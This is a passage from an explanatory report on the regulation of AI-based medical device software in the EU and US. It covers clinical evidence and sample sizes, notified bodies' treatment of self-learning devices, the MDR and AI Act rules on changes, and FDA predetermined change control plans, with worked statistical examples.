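| What the company wants to show | People with the disease | Consecutive patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to within 5 points | 139 | 2,780 |
| The same for women and men separately | 278 | 5,560 |
| Sensitivity above 85%, with an 80% chance of passing | 363 | 7,260 |
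| Sensitivity to within 5 points in a group that makes up 10% of patients | 139 in that group | 27,800 |

A study of 2,780 patients would include only about 14 ill people from the group in the last row. If the software found 13 of them, its true sensitivity in that group could be anywhere from 66% to almost 100%. Extra images of the same patients add less information than images of new patients. Three images from each of 46 patients make 138 images, but if results from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only as much information as about 69 independent images, and the margin of error grows from 5 percentage points to 7.

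The FDA recommends reporting results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and equipment. A company that makes a specific claim about a subgroup needs enough patients in it to support the claim statistically; otherwise it needs only "reasonable numbers" in each group. This is a practical compromise, since few companies could afford 27,800 patients for every small group, but it also lets a company save a lot of money by making no specific claims about the groups for which its evidence is weakest.

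### From a good model to a useful product

A doctor may misread a correct output or trust a wrong one. Team-NB and IG-NB therefore ask whether the manufacturer has tested whether users understand the results, and whether users check the product or "blindly trust" it. *Usability Engineering for Medical Devices using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology* (2024), by specialists from consultancies and manufacturers including Siemens and Philips, explains step by step how to apply the existing usability standard, IEC 62366-1, to devices that use machine learning. The FDA requires formal testing with users when a mistake in using the device could cause serious harm.

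For software that helps doctors interpret images, the FDA usually relies on a reader study. Doctors read the same images with and without the software, and the company compares their accuracy. A standalone test of the model cannot replace this, because a model that finds only the tumours radiologists would have found anyway may have excellent sensitivity without affecting their work.

In the EU, the clinical evaluation must link all of this to a benefit for patients. Team-NB and IG-NB ask for evidence that the expected benefit occurs, measured against criteria fixed in advance, and that it compares well with the state of the art. The manufacturer must also justify its decision on whether a new clinical study is needed, and explain why results from one region or patient group apply to another. The manufacturer may conclude that existing data are enough, and the notified body has to decide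 whether it agrees.

### The case for old data

Much of the evidence for diagnostic software is retrospective, which means the company runs the model on images that hospitals collected earlier for other reasons. The FDA accepts such studies if the company specifies in advance how it will select and process the archived data, and hides the correct answers from the people who interpret the software's output. US law also requires the FDA to ask for the least burdensome evidence that will answer its questions.

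There are good practical reasons to test on archived images. GE tested its 2019 model on 376 images with a collapsed lung. At a prevalence of 4%, a study of consecutive patients would have needed about 9,400 X-rays to find as many. Archived images also let a company include rare cases and several hospitals, and compare doctors and software on exactly the same patients. X-rays don't change in storage, and testing on old ones doesn't put patients at risk from an untested program.

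These arguments apply to whether the model reads images correctly. They are much weaker on whether patients benefit, because a retrospective study cannot show whether staff respond to the model's flags or start ignoring them. The archive may also leave out the blurred and incomplete images that a hospital produces every day. Old data are of limited use for a product that acts on the patient, because each dose changes the next reading. Beta Bionics, for example, had to test its insulin software on people.

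### What authorised devices had behind them

*How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined what manufacturers reported in the FDA's public summaries for 130 devices that the agency authorised between 2015 and 2020. The summaries described only retrospective studies for 126 devices and did not report testing at more than one site for 93. Only 17 summaries mentioned performance in demographic subgroups. The researchers also trained their own collapsed-lung detectors on X-rays from one hospital at a time and found that performance dropped substantially at other hospitals, which supports the FDA's preference for separate test sites.

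Later counts suggest the gaps persisted. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covered 903 devices. The summaries for 505 of them (56%) reported a clinical performance study, and those for another 24% stated that there had been none. Among the 505, 29% reported results by sex and 23% by age, and only 12 devices had a randomised trial. *A Scoping Review of Reporting Gaps in FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) found that only 3.6% of 692 summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests.

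These figures probably understate the evidence. Manufacturers write the summaries and may have left out results that the FDA saw. Some products, such as programs that reduce noise in a scan, may also need only laboratory tests. Still, a hospital that wants to know whether a product works for its own patients usually has only the public summary and the manufacturer's claims. In the EU it often has less, because the MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, and most diagnostic software is in neither group.

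## How do European notified bodies treat medical devices that change?

Notified bodies generally refuse to certify a medical device that retrains itself while in use. Team-NB and IG-NB report in their questionnaire that manufacturers of such devices have struggled to prove conformity, so notified bodies do not consider the devices "certifiable" unless the manufacturer takes measures to keep them operating safely within the scope of the validation. This practice is not a ban, since the MDR does not mention machine learning and the two associations leave each decision to the notified body.

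IG-NB, the German group, wrote the earlier versions of the questionnaire alone. It distinguished static AI, which has finished learning before sale, from dynamic AI, which keeps learning in the field. It considered only static AI certifiable in principle, because a manufacturer has to validate a system against its intended purpose. Later wording kept this reasoning but added the exception for devices that stay within their validated scope.

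A manufacturer must validate software before selling it, and the notified body assesses the proof. Learning generally changes how the device performs. A change above some threshold, which Team-NB and IG-NB do not specify, may count as significant, and a significant change needs a new conformity assessment before the new version goes on the market. But if a device's model retrains itself every night, the new version is in use on patients the next morning, before any assessor could have examined it.

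The exception suits some products much better than others. The questionnaire asks whether the manufacturer has set operational limits, such as a maximum dose, and how it ensures that the device stays within them. Such limits work well for the iLet insulin system, which adapts only a few settings, but they do little for a triage model. The model's scores can stay within the required range of 0 to 1 while it gets steadily worse at identifying urgent patients.

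The MDR also requires software to ensure "repeatability", which the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* identifies as a particular problem. If the word means identical outputs under the same conditions, a learning device can comply only if the conditions include the data it has learned from. The iLet is repeatable if they include the user's whole history. A neural network that retrains itself could pass the same test only if the manufacturer recorded every training example and could reproduce the training exactly.

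### How a change goes through the MDR

Most changes to devices are deliberate: an engineer retrains a model or adds a feature, and the manufacturer decides when to release it. Section 4.10 of the MDR's Annex IX sets out the procedure:

1. The manufacturer works out whether the planned change could affect the device's safety, its performance or the conditions prescribed for its use. If not, it records the reasons and releases the change.
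2. If the change could have such an effect, the manufacturer informs the notified body and waits.
3. The notified body decides whether the device needs a new conformity assessment or only a review of the change.
4. In a limited review, it examines the change and, if satisfied, issues a supplement to the certificate.

The word "could" covers even possible effects, including improvements in performance. But the manufacturer makes the first decision alone. If it wrongly concludes that a change is harmless, the notified body may not find out until an auditor reads the records, perhaps a year later. The manufacturer also has a reason to judge the change harmless, since steps 3 and 4 can delay the release by months.

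Section 4.10 applies only to devices whose technical documentation has its own certificate, chiefly class III devices and some implants. Most diagnostic software is in class IIa or IIb, where the certificate covers the quality management system. Section 2.4 of the same annex requires the manufacturer to report plans for substantial changes to that system or to the range of devices it covers. The MDR also requires notified bodies to include in their contracts a duty to report changes to a device's design or intended purpose. So the manufacturer of a class IIa program usually has to report a major change too, but how much it reports depends more on its contract and procedures. The legal debate about learning devices has nevertheless concentrated on section 4.10.

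### Three changes to a collapsed-lung detector

Suppose a company sells a locked collapsed-lung detector in the EU. A notified body has assessed the detector's file, which covers adults and three models of X-ray machine. The company now wants to make three changes to the detector. The MDR has no list that settles such cases, so another notified body might decide them differently.

The company adds 20,000 adult images from the same three machines to the training data and retrains the model. The architecture, intended purpose and instructions stay the same, but nearly every weight changes. Of 376 test images with a collapsed lung, the old version found 317. The new version finds 20 that the old one missed and misses 12 that the old one found, so it finds 325, and sensitivity rises from 84.3% to 86.4%.

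With 20 gains and 12 losses, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.8 to +5.1 percentage points, so the company hasn't shown that the new version is better. If its acceptance criterion was that sensitivity must not fall by more than 3 points, it has shown that the new version meets it, provided the test images are new to the developers. The company should report the change because it could affect performance. The notified body will probably do a limited review, asking whether the 12 new misses have something in common, such as being small collapses, and then issue a supplement.

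If hospitals start buying a fourth model of X-ray machine and the company wants to add it to the list in the instructions, it may not have to change the weights. But adding the machine falls under section 4.10 even if the software is identical, because the list is one of the conditions prescribed for use.

The main difficulty is getting evidence, because a new machine has no archive of old images. As before, measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points takes 139 patients with a collapsed lung. If 4% of patients have a collapsed lung, that means about 3,475 X-rays from the new machine. A smaller study might be enough if technical measurements show that the images closely resemble those from a machine already on the list. The company could have avoided the problem by validating the detector for a range of image properties rather than for named machines. Then it would only have to show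 that the fourth machine's images fall within that range.

Section 4.10 applies to changes the manufacturer plans. If a hospital updates the software on one of the three original machines and the images become brighter, as happened with the mammography scanners, nobody has planned a change to the detector, so there is nothing to report until the effects show up in use.

**Extension to children.** The company excluded children from the intended purpose to simplify the first file, and now it wants to include them. It could do this by deleting the word "adult" from the label, without changing any code, but this is the largest of the changes because almost none of the existing evidence applies. In infants, for example, the thymus takes up far more of the upper chest than in adults. The company needs children's images, people qualified to label them, a new risk analysis and a revised clinical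 evaluation. A new conformity assessment is likely, although section 4.10 lets the notified body decide that a supplement is enough.

How much a model changes is a poor guide to how much review is needed. Retraining changes almost all of the weights but may need only a limited review. Extending the product to children can invalidate most of the case for approval, even if no weights change.

### The AI Act's exception for planned changes

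The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of rules for the same products. *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), guidance that the Medical Device Coordination Group issued jointly with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board, explains that AI is "high-risk" under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body has to take part in the device's assessment. That includes everything in class IIa and above, but not software that a hospital makes for its own use or most class I devices. The notified body checks compliance with the AI Act during the MDR assessment, so there is one procedure and one technical file.

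The AI Act has its own term, "substantial modification", for a change that needs a new assessment. This is a change that the provider (the manufacturer, for a medical device) did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43(4) explicitly excludes changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation at the first assessment. Such a description is in effect a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA uses for the same purpose.

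| | MDR, Annex IX, section 4.10 | AI Act, Article 43(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that need review | Any that could affect safety, performance or conditions of use | Unplanned ones that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose |
| Exception for changes planned in advance | None in the text | Yes, if they were in the file at the first assessment |
| Result of the review | A supplement or a new conformity assessment | A new conformity assessment |

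The explicit exception covers only systems that continue to learn, which are the systems notified bodies are least willing to certify. Read literally, it does not cover a manufacturer that retrains a locked model by hand once a year with full testing. The definition of substantial modification probably exempts this retraining anyway, because the provider planned it. Among the changes to the collapsed-lung detector, retraining would be the easiest to describe in advance. The company could also plan for a new scanner by specifying the image properties and tests in the file. Extending the detector's use to children is much less likely to qualify. Hogan Lovells expects the exception to apply only to gradual changes that do not substantially alter a device's functionality or intended use.

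Under Article 15(4), developers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the data the system later receives, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. This rule only partly fits the loops that Vaid and colleagues simulated, because those can start from a perfectly accurate, unbiased prediction.

The same loop can also arise when a manufacturer retrains a locked model on hospital records. Article 15(4) does not apply to that case, but the Act partly covers it elsewhere by requiring providers to examine their training data for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs. For devices that continue to learn, the Medical Device Coordination Group relies on monitoring after sale to identify new risks and to inform users and, where necessary, notified bodies about updates. It doesn't specify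 how a manufacturer should detect a feedback loop or what remedy would be sufficient.

### Does the exception also apply under the MDR?

A change can be exempt from a new assessment under the AI Act and still need one under the MDR. In their joint guidance, the Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board try to prevent this. They reason that a change should also not count as a change to the certified device under section 4.10 if the manufacturer determined it in advance and it was assessed in the first conformity assessment. The manufacturer must specify such changes clearly, describe the performance it expects at the start, and set out how it will validate and manage later versions. It must also include the rule in its own procedure for managing changes.

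This reading has some merit, because if a notified body approves both the model and the rule for updating it, a device that follows the rule is still doing what the body approved. The FDA apparently took the same view of the iLet.

Hogan Lovells welcomes the interpretation but doubts that notified bodies can rely on it. The MDR requires them to assess changes that could affect safety or performance, and contains no exception for learning devices. The guidance is not binding, as its opening pages state, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. If a planned update harmed patients, a court might find that the notified body had failed in its legal duty to assess the update. Hogan Lovells adds that the Court of Justice's case law has increased the liability risk for notified bodies. In a 2017 case about defective breast implants from the French company PIP, the Court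 of Justice left it to national law whether patients can hold a notified body liable for failing in its duties.

This objection is hard to answer on the wording of the two laws. "Substantial modification" is a concept from the AI Act, as the joint guidance also accepts, so an exception from it doesn't remove a duty under another law. The two groups can recommend that notified bodies read section 4.10 narrowly, but they cannot amend it.

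A notified body might have a safer route within the MDR. Section 4.10 requires it to assess "planned changes" but does not state that it must assess them one at a time. It could examine a narrow set of future versions, along with the tests each must pass, and issue one supplement for all of them. COCIR's view that the MDR already allows changes within limits set before the assessment supports this reading. However, the retrained model would not exist yet, so the notified body would be approving the test without seeing its result. That seems defensible if a model is retrained yearly on the same kind of images and must pass a strict test, but much less so if it learns from whatever data arrive.

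Sampling creates another problem, which better wording in section 4.10 would not solve. The Medical Device Coordination Group confirms that the MDR's sampling rules for class IIa and IIb files also apply to AI Act documentation. A manufacturer could therefore place a plan for future changes in a file that no outside expert reads before the product goes on sale. The joint guidance assumes that someone assessed the plan at the start, but for a device outside the sample, the notified body may have assessed only the manufacturer's general procedure for writing such plans.

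More detailed guidance would help notified bodies, even if it were not binding. The Medical Device Coordination Group expected the IMDRF's work on PCCPs to be a basis for EU guidance, and the IMDRF has since published its document. The European Commission also has to issue guidelines on substantial modification. The two groups will then need to work out how those guidelines apply to medical devices. Hogan Lovells advises manufacturers to follow the IMDRF's approach until specific EU guidance exists.

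### The new dates, and what stays the same

None of the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to medical devices yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and gave manufacturers of AI products under sectoral safety laws another 12 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. Mondaq's *EU AI Act omnibus provisional deal announced* had reported the new date, 2 August 2028, when the negotiators reached their agreement.

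Under the joint guidance, a device placed on the market before the AI Act's requirements apply does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly on or after that date. By the same reasoning, the cutoff is now 2 August 2028. "Placing on the market" refers to each individual product, not the type, so a company cannot keep selling new copies under the old rules after the cutoff just because it sold the first one in 2025. But a significant update could bring existing installations under the Act, so the company may prefer to leave them alone, which is unfortunate if the old version has started to drift.

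The more contentious question was whether the AI Act should apply directly to medical devices. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. Products under Section A laws must meet the Act's high-risk requirements as well as those of their own law. Products under Section B laws must meet them only if the EU writes corresponding requirements into those laws. The European Parliament wanted to write the requirements into the medical device rules, but the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on keeping both sets of requirements and prevailed, according to the trade association MedTech Europe. Machinery did get an exemption from direct application.

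Medical devices got a smaller concession. The Commission may limit particular AI Act requirements where the sectoral law already gives equivalent protection of health, safety or fundamental rights. It must specify which products and requirements are affected, and it must not lower the level of protection. This could reduce duplicate paperwork for manufacturers, but it doesn't add an exception to section 4.10 of the MDR.

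MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* supports moving medical devices to Section B. It gives the example of pathology software that detects cancer. The software's manufacturer already has to demonstrate clinical validity and manage safety throughout the product's life, so the paper argues that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work without adding a meaningful safety check. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argues that the move would leave devices with the "high-risk" label but without meaningful high-risk obligations, and that copying the requirements into the MDR would not close the gap.

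MedTech Europe's argument is persuasive for clinical evidence, which the MDR already covers in detail. The Act also places its checks inside the MDR procedure. The argument is weaker for requirements the MDR does not spell out, such as automatic logging and examining training data for bias. The Medical Device Coordination Group notes that the MDR does not explicitly address risks specific to AI.

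### The proposal to revise the MDR

The same dispute has continued in the MDR reform. The European Commission (2025) proposed the revision, COM(2025) 1023, on 16 December 2025, after an evaluation found that shortcomings in the rules were making devices less available and hindering innovation. The proposal would move medical devices from Section A to Section B. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then apply only if the Commission adopted a further act to apply them. The 2026 amendment of the AI Act left devices in Section A, but the MDR reform could still reverse that.

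The Parliament's public health committee has approved a version of the proposal that largely retains the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* reports that the Council adopted its negotiating position on 8 December 2026. The current MDR, including its section 4.10, applies until the Parliament and the Council agree on a final text.

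The joint guidance relies on Article 43(4) of the AI Act to exempt planned changes under the MDR. The move to Section B could remove that legal basis, because sectoral laws are to take over only the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which include the rule on feedback loops but not Article 43(4). The revised MDR would then need its own provision for the exemption. Such a provision would be better than the present arrangement anyway, because it could bind notified bodies and courts and state who must review the plan.

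TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned in September 2026 against taking medical devices out of the AI Act through the MDR reform, in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). It criticised the Council's position in December for reducing independent checks and AI safety requirements. Testing organisations earn fees from assessments, so they have an interest in keeping them, just as MedTech Europe's members have an interest in avoiding them. But TÜV-Verband does propose less checking and lower costs for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety. For learned components, that record would have to include the results of past updates, since a company may build an excellent first version and then retrain it carelessly.

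### Will there be enough assessors?

The MDR has had too few notified bodies almost from the start. According to the European Commission, stricter requirements, limited certification capacity and poorly prepared manufacturers together created a risk of device shortages and of critical devices disappearing from the market. The EU therefore extended the transition for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class. The lack of notified bodies also led to the AI questionnaire, because the Medical Device Coordination Group's response included asking notified bodies for common guidance to help manufacturers with their applications.

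The AI Act adds work to each assessment. The notified body must examine how the manufacturer governs its data, keeps logs and provides for human oversight. It can obtain access to the training and test data where relevant, and it must run adequate tests itself if the manufacturer's tests do not satisfy it. Most of these tasks are unlike checking the sterility of an implant, and the people who can do them are in demand elsewhere.

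A notified body needs authority under the AI Act, in addition to its designation under the MDR, to assess high-risk AI. Two full designation procedures would take up the time of the same experts and authorities, so the 2026 amendment provides for a single application and a unified assessment where the sectoral law has such a procedure. It also allows bodies already designated under the MDR to assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026, under certain conditions.

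That period ends on 27 January 2028, about six months before the requirements start to apply to medical devices. A notified body without an AI Act designation by then could be unable to do this work when manufacturers most need it. The longer transition for older devices ends on 31 December 2028 and covers many software products that needed no notified body under the previous rules. Late applications for those products will therefore compete for assessors with the first wave of AI Act assessments.

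Notified bodies have limited capacity, which gives them a practical reason to approve changes in advance, since one review of a good plan could replace several reviews of routine retraining. But assessing a plan takes more expertise in machine learning than checking whether a finished version passed its tests, because the assessor has to judge whether the planned tests would catch a bad model that nobody has built yet.

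## How does the US regulator approve changes in advance?

Unlike the MDR, US device law explicitly exempts changes that the regulator has approved in advance. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets a manufacturer change a device without a new 510(k) or a supplement to a premarket approval if the change is consistent with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that the FDA has cleared or approved. Congress added the section in December 2022 as part of a spending law.

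The FDA first described such plans in its discussion paper of April 2019, which included 18 questions for the public. Healthcare Dive presents them as a solution for AI devices on the market, which were locked and could not adapt. The agency followed with an action plan in 2021, draft guidance in April 2023 and final guidance in December 2024. RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance* notes that the 2022 law gave the agency explicit authority for what it was already proposing. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, an official pointed out that section 515C covers every type of device, with or without AI.

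Under section 515C, the changed device must stay within its intended use and, if it went through 510(k), must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may also require labelling to be updated as the device changes, require notification if the device does not work as the plan intended, and set performance requirements for each change. Section 515C mentions only 510(k) and premarket approval, but the agency also accepts plans in De Novo requests. For these requests, it expects to write special controls, which may include requirements for the plan.

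Most of the detail is in the guidance, which is not binding. The current version dates from 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens, and the FDA lists it as final. It seems to be a light revision of the December 2024 text. *RA/QA News Roll* (2025), a newsletter from the consultancy The FDA Group, reports that the agency removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy, such as the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The August rules summarised in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) match those of December, as do the flowchart and the six example products.

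### What the plan has to contain

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is optional, and a company can still submit each major change separately. A company that wants a plan submits it with the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. The plan should list only changes that would otherwise need a new submission, since the company can handle smaller ones through its quality system. If the plan has faults that the company cannot fix during the review, the agency may still authorise the device once the company withdraws the plan. An authorised plan becomes part of the device's technical description, and the authorisation letter cites its title and version number.

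The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and how well the device should perform afterwards. The FDA recommends that it contain only a few specific changes, which the company can test. For example, "retrain on new X-rays from the same machines to raise sensitivity from 88% to at least 91%" might be acceptable, but "improve the model over time" would be too vague.

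The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the company will make, test and release each change. It has four components, and the FDA suggests dozens of questions to consider when writing them.

| Component | What the company describes | One of the questions to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | How it will collect, label and store new data, and keep test data from the developers | If it uses the same test data repeatedly, how will it stop developers from learning too much about them? |
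| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and how it will limit overfitting | Does retraining start on a fixed date, after a certain amount of new data, or when drift appears? |
| Performance evaluation | The study design, measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria | How will it check that a gain in sensitivity has not cost too much specificity? |
| Update procedures | How the new version reaches users, what they learn about it and how the company monitors it | When will it return devices to an earlier version? |

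Different changes may need different methods. A company might evaluate a retrained model on archived images, but a change that affects how doctors use the output may need to be tested with doctors. The FDA therefore suggests a table that matches each change to its methods in all four components, so that a reviewer can see whether any change lacks a test. If the company plans to test an update less thoroughly than it tested the original device, it has to justify the difference. More comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes.

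The company must also evaluate what it did not mean to change. For instance, if the software controls hardware, the company has to check the hardware's behaviour. It may also need to check that alarms still work after an update to reusable equipment.

The third part is the impact assessment, which sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and explains how the protocol deals with those risks. The company compares the unchanged device with versions that each include one change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what all of them do together. This matters because changes that are harmless separately can cause harm when combined. For example, a plan might allow a company to add a new X-ray machine and to retrain its model. If most of the new training images then come from the new machine, the model may get worse on images from the old ones.

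### Which changes qualify

The FDA names three types of change that may be suitable:

- better measured performance, from retraining on new data of the same kind and from the same intended patients
- new inputs, such as images from another make of scanner, or in limited cases a new variable such as the patient's age
- some changes in use, such as a claim for a subgroup of the original patients for whom the company previously had too little data.

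The list isn't exhaustive, and the agency may refuse a change even if it is one of these types. It weighs the risks and benefits of each device, so it may accept a change in a program that sorts images but refuse the same change in one that controls treatment. It encourages companies to ask for feedback before they submit a plan, particularly for high-risk, life-supporting or implanted devices.

Section 515C rules out any change to the intended use. This makes practical sense because the protocol contains tests for only one purpose. A protocol for detecting misplaced feeding tubes has no labelled examples of collapsed lungs and no acceptance criterion for finding them, so following it would not show whether a model can find them. A new intended use would also undermine a 510(k) device's equivalence to its predicate.

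The agency also generally excludes changes to the indications for use, which are the condition a device addresses and the patients it is for. It considers most such changes too difficult to assess in advance, but may accept a few, such as naming an additional component that the device can work with. An American plan for the European collapsed-lung detector could therefore cover retraining and probably the fourth X-ray machine, but almost certainly not the extension to children.

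A plan also does not cover every improvement that results from it. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains software that detects when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable, and finds that the new model can predict instability before it starts. The company needs a new submission before it can advertise this, because the plan has no method for testing predictions. In another example, retraining improves the detection of shoulder abnormalities in some of the children for whom the device is already authorised. The company needs a new submission to claim this improvement on the label, because the plan did not include that claim.

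### From a finished update to a release

When a new version is ready, the manufacturer works through the following steps:

1. It checks whether the plan's description of modifications includes the change.
2. If so, it checks whether it followed the protocol's methods and whether the new version met the acceptance criteria.
3. If the answer to both is yes, it documents the change and its analysis, updates the label and releases the version. It does not send the FDA a new submission.
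4. If either answer is no, it treats the change like a change to a device without a plan and uses the FDA's ordinary guidance to decide whether it needs a new submission.

If the answer at step 2 is "no" for a change listed in the plan, the company will nearly always need to make a new submission, because the plan should contain only changes that would otherwise have required one. Whether an unlisted change needs a new submission depends on its size. For example, a company can correct a spelling mistake on a screen without seeking approval.

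The FDA calls it a deviation if a company does not or cannot follow its plan. In one of its examples, a company retrains a model that recommends ventilator settings. The retraining goes as planned, but the company has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, and the FDA concludes that the company needs a new submission. Test results depend heavily on how experts label the data, and a more lenient reference standard could let a worse model pass.

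A company doesn't deviate from its plan if it decides not to make a planned change or submits one for separate review. The FDA strongly encourages companies that consider a deviation insignificant to discuss it with the agency.

The protocol must state that if an update fails its acceptance criteria, the company will record the failure and will not implement the change. The FDA has not seen the new version. It has authorised in advance any version that the company makes in a certain way and that passes certain tests. A version that fails, however narrowly, is therefore not authorised. The FDA includes missed performance criteria among its examples of deviations, but a company is free not to make a planned change, so a failed test should cause no legal trouble as long as the version stays off the market.

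The one exception is that the company may repeat the test if it investigates and finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. A corrupted file transfer would presumably count as such a cause, but a model's poor performance on images from one hospital would not.

If a company releases a version that breaches the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded", two legal categories of product that companies may not ship across state lines. The FDA can then ask for a seizure or an injunction, among other measures. The release can be illegal even if no patient is harmed, because following the plan is a condition of selling the changed device.

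### Two rules about which version to compare

A company has to test each new version against both the original device and the last modified version. The comparison with the last modified version protects hospitals from an update that makes their current product worse, and the comparison with the original limits how far small losses in performance can add up.

If a company uses another firm's device as the predicate for its 510(k), and that device has a PCCP, section 515C requires the company to compare its own device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. Suppose Zebra Medical Vision had had a PCCP for HealthPNX and had used it to raise sensitivity from 93% to 96% before GE submitted its collapsed-lung detector in 2019. GE would still have had to compare its detector with the 93% version.

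This keeps the comparison tied to a version whose results the FDA has reviewed. If an update under a plan made a device worse, competitors could not compare their own devices with the weaker version. But they also don't have to match an improved version, even if every hospital has been using it for years.

The updated version can become a predicate once the FDA clears it in a later submission, such as one for a feature that the plan did not cover. That submission should summarise the changes made under the plan so that reviewers understand the current device, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether those changes were adequate. Updates that only the manufacturer judged can therefore become part of the standard for other companies' products, although the FDA must still decide that the device as a whole qualifies for clearance.

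### Automatic updates and local versions

The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates, preferably with limits on their range, but this commits it to very little. It gives no criteria for accepting such plans, and none of its six examples involves a device that retrains itself. In each case it will take into account the device's benefits and risks, the particular changes and its own experience with such plans. It recommends discussing the details before submission.

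The rule about failed updates still applies, so software would have to complete the whole protocol before each update. That seems feasible for a device with a few adjustable settings and quick feedback, but hardly feasible for a triage model that retrains itself every night and doesn't get reliable labels until weeks later.

The guidance also leaves unclear when a device that adapts to its user needs a plan for those changes. The iLet insulin system apparently did not need one, but a company whose product adapts more than the iLet and less than a self-training neural network would have to ask the regulator.

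For local changes, the FDA asks what local conditions justify a separate version. The label must reflect the version each user has, including any changes for a particular site. The agency also recognises that companies may need to monitor local and automatic updates differently from those they release manually to all sites.

In its ventilator example, the FDA describes a local change it would allow. The company obtains new data on patients with a particular disorder, retrains the model for specific sites, and checks the model's recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events. It then releases the update only at those sites.

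The guidance doesn't specify how many local patients are needed to test each version. Finding enough could be a serious obstacle. If each test needs 139 patients with the disease, as in the earlier calculation, testing local versions at 30 hospitals would require 4,170, and a small hospital might not see 139 in a year. The company could combine the hospitals' results, but good average performance would not show that every local version works.

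### One plan and three updates

A hypothetical company sells software that flags chest X-rays that may show a misplaced feeding tube, much like a product in the FDA's examples. In its first test, the original version flagged 88% of the misplaced tubes and left 92% of the correctly placed ones unflagged. The company's predetermined change control plan (PCCP) allows it to retrain the model on new X-rays of adults to improve sensitivity, and to support more X-ray machines if their images meet a written specification.

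For each retraining, the protocol requires new test images from five hospitals that supplied no training data. The images must show 400 misplaced and 1,000 correctly placed tubes. Three radiologists label each image independently, and a separate team withholds the images from the developers. The company then runs the original, last released and new versions of the model on the same images.

The acceptance criteria require the whole 95% confidence interval for each difference between versions to be above a limit. A limit below zero is a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that the company and the FDA agreed to tolerate. The FDA does not prescribe such margins, so the company proposed and justified these. The table gives the results in percentage points.

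| Difference | Limit | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, compared with the original | Above 0 | +1.9 to +8.1 | +0.9 to +7.1 |
| Sensitivity, compared with the last release | Above −3 | +1.9 to +8.1 | **−3.9 to +1.9** |
| Specificity, compared with the original | Above −2 | −1.8 to +0.8 | −1.4 to +1.0 |
| Specificity, compared with the last release | Above −2 | −1.8 to +0.8 | −1.0 to +1.4 |

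Version 2 passes. The original finds 352 of the 400 misplaced tubes and version 2 finds 372, so sensitivity rises from 88% to 93%. The new version finds 30 that the original missed and misses 10 that the original found. False alarms increase slightly, from 80 to 85, but the interval stays above the limit. (The last release is still the original at this point, so both comparisons have the same result.)

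The company does not submit a new 510(k) for the new version. It documents the tests, puts the new figures on the label and gives the version a new device identifier. It tells hospitals what has changed and what data it used, and keeps the old version ready in case monitoring reveals a problem.

A year later, the company retrains the model again. On a new set of test images, the original finds 350 misplaced tubes, version 2 finds 370 and version 3 finds 366. Version 3 is better than the original and raises two fewer false alarms than version 2. But it finds 16 tubes that version 2 missed and misses 20 that version 2 found, a measured loss of 1 percentage point. The test cannot rule out a loss of 3.9 points, so version 3 fails the company's agreed requirement to rule out a loss of more than 3 points.

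Version 2 therefore stays in use, and the company records the failure. It can train another candidate and test it under the protocol, or submit version 3 in a new 510(k) and argue that the possible loss is acceptable. It can't change the limit to 4 points on its own, because a change to an authorised plan generally needs a new submission too. If the protocol fixed the number of test images, the company also can't keep adding images until the result improves.

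The company could have made this outcome less likely by planning a larger test. If version 3 really is 1 point less sensitive than version 2, and the two versions disagree on 9% of the misplaced tubes, as they did here, the test needs about 1,760 misplaced tubes to have an 80% chance of showing that the loss is under 3 points. With 400, the chance is about 25%. A plan with strict limits and small tests will block many harmless updates, which is safe but makes the plan less useful.

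For the third update, the company uses its X-rays to train the model to detect collapsed lungs. The new function is as accurate as the feeding-tube detector, and hospitals want it. As in the FDA's own example, the company needs a new submission because the plan does not include the function. No amount of testing under the old protocol would change this. The company also could not have included the function at the start, because finding collapsed lungs is a new intended use.

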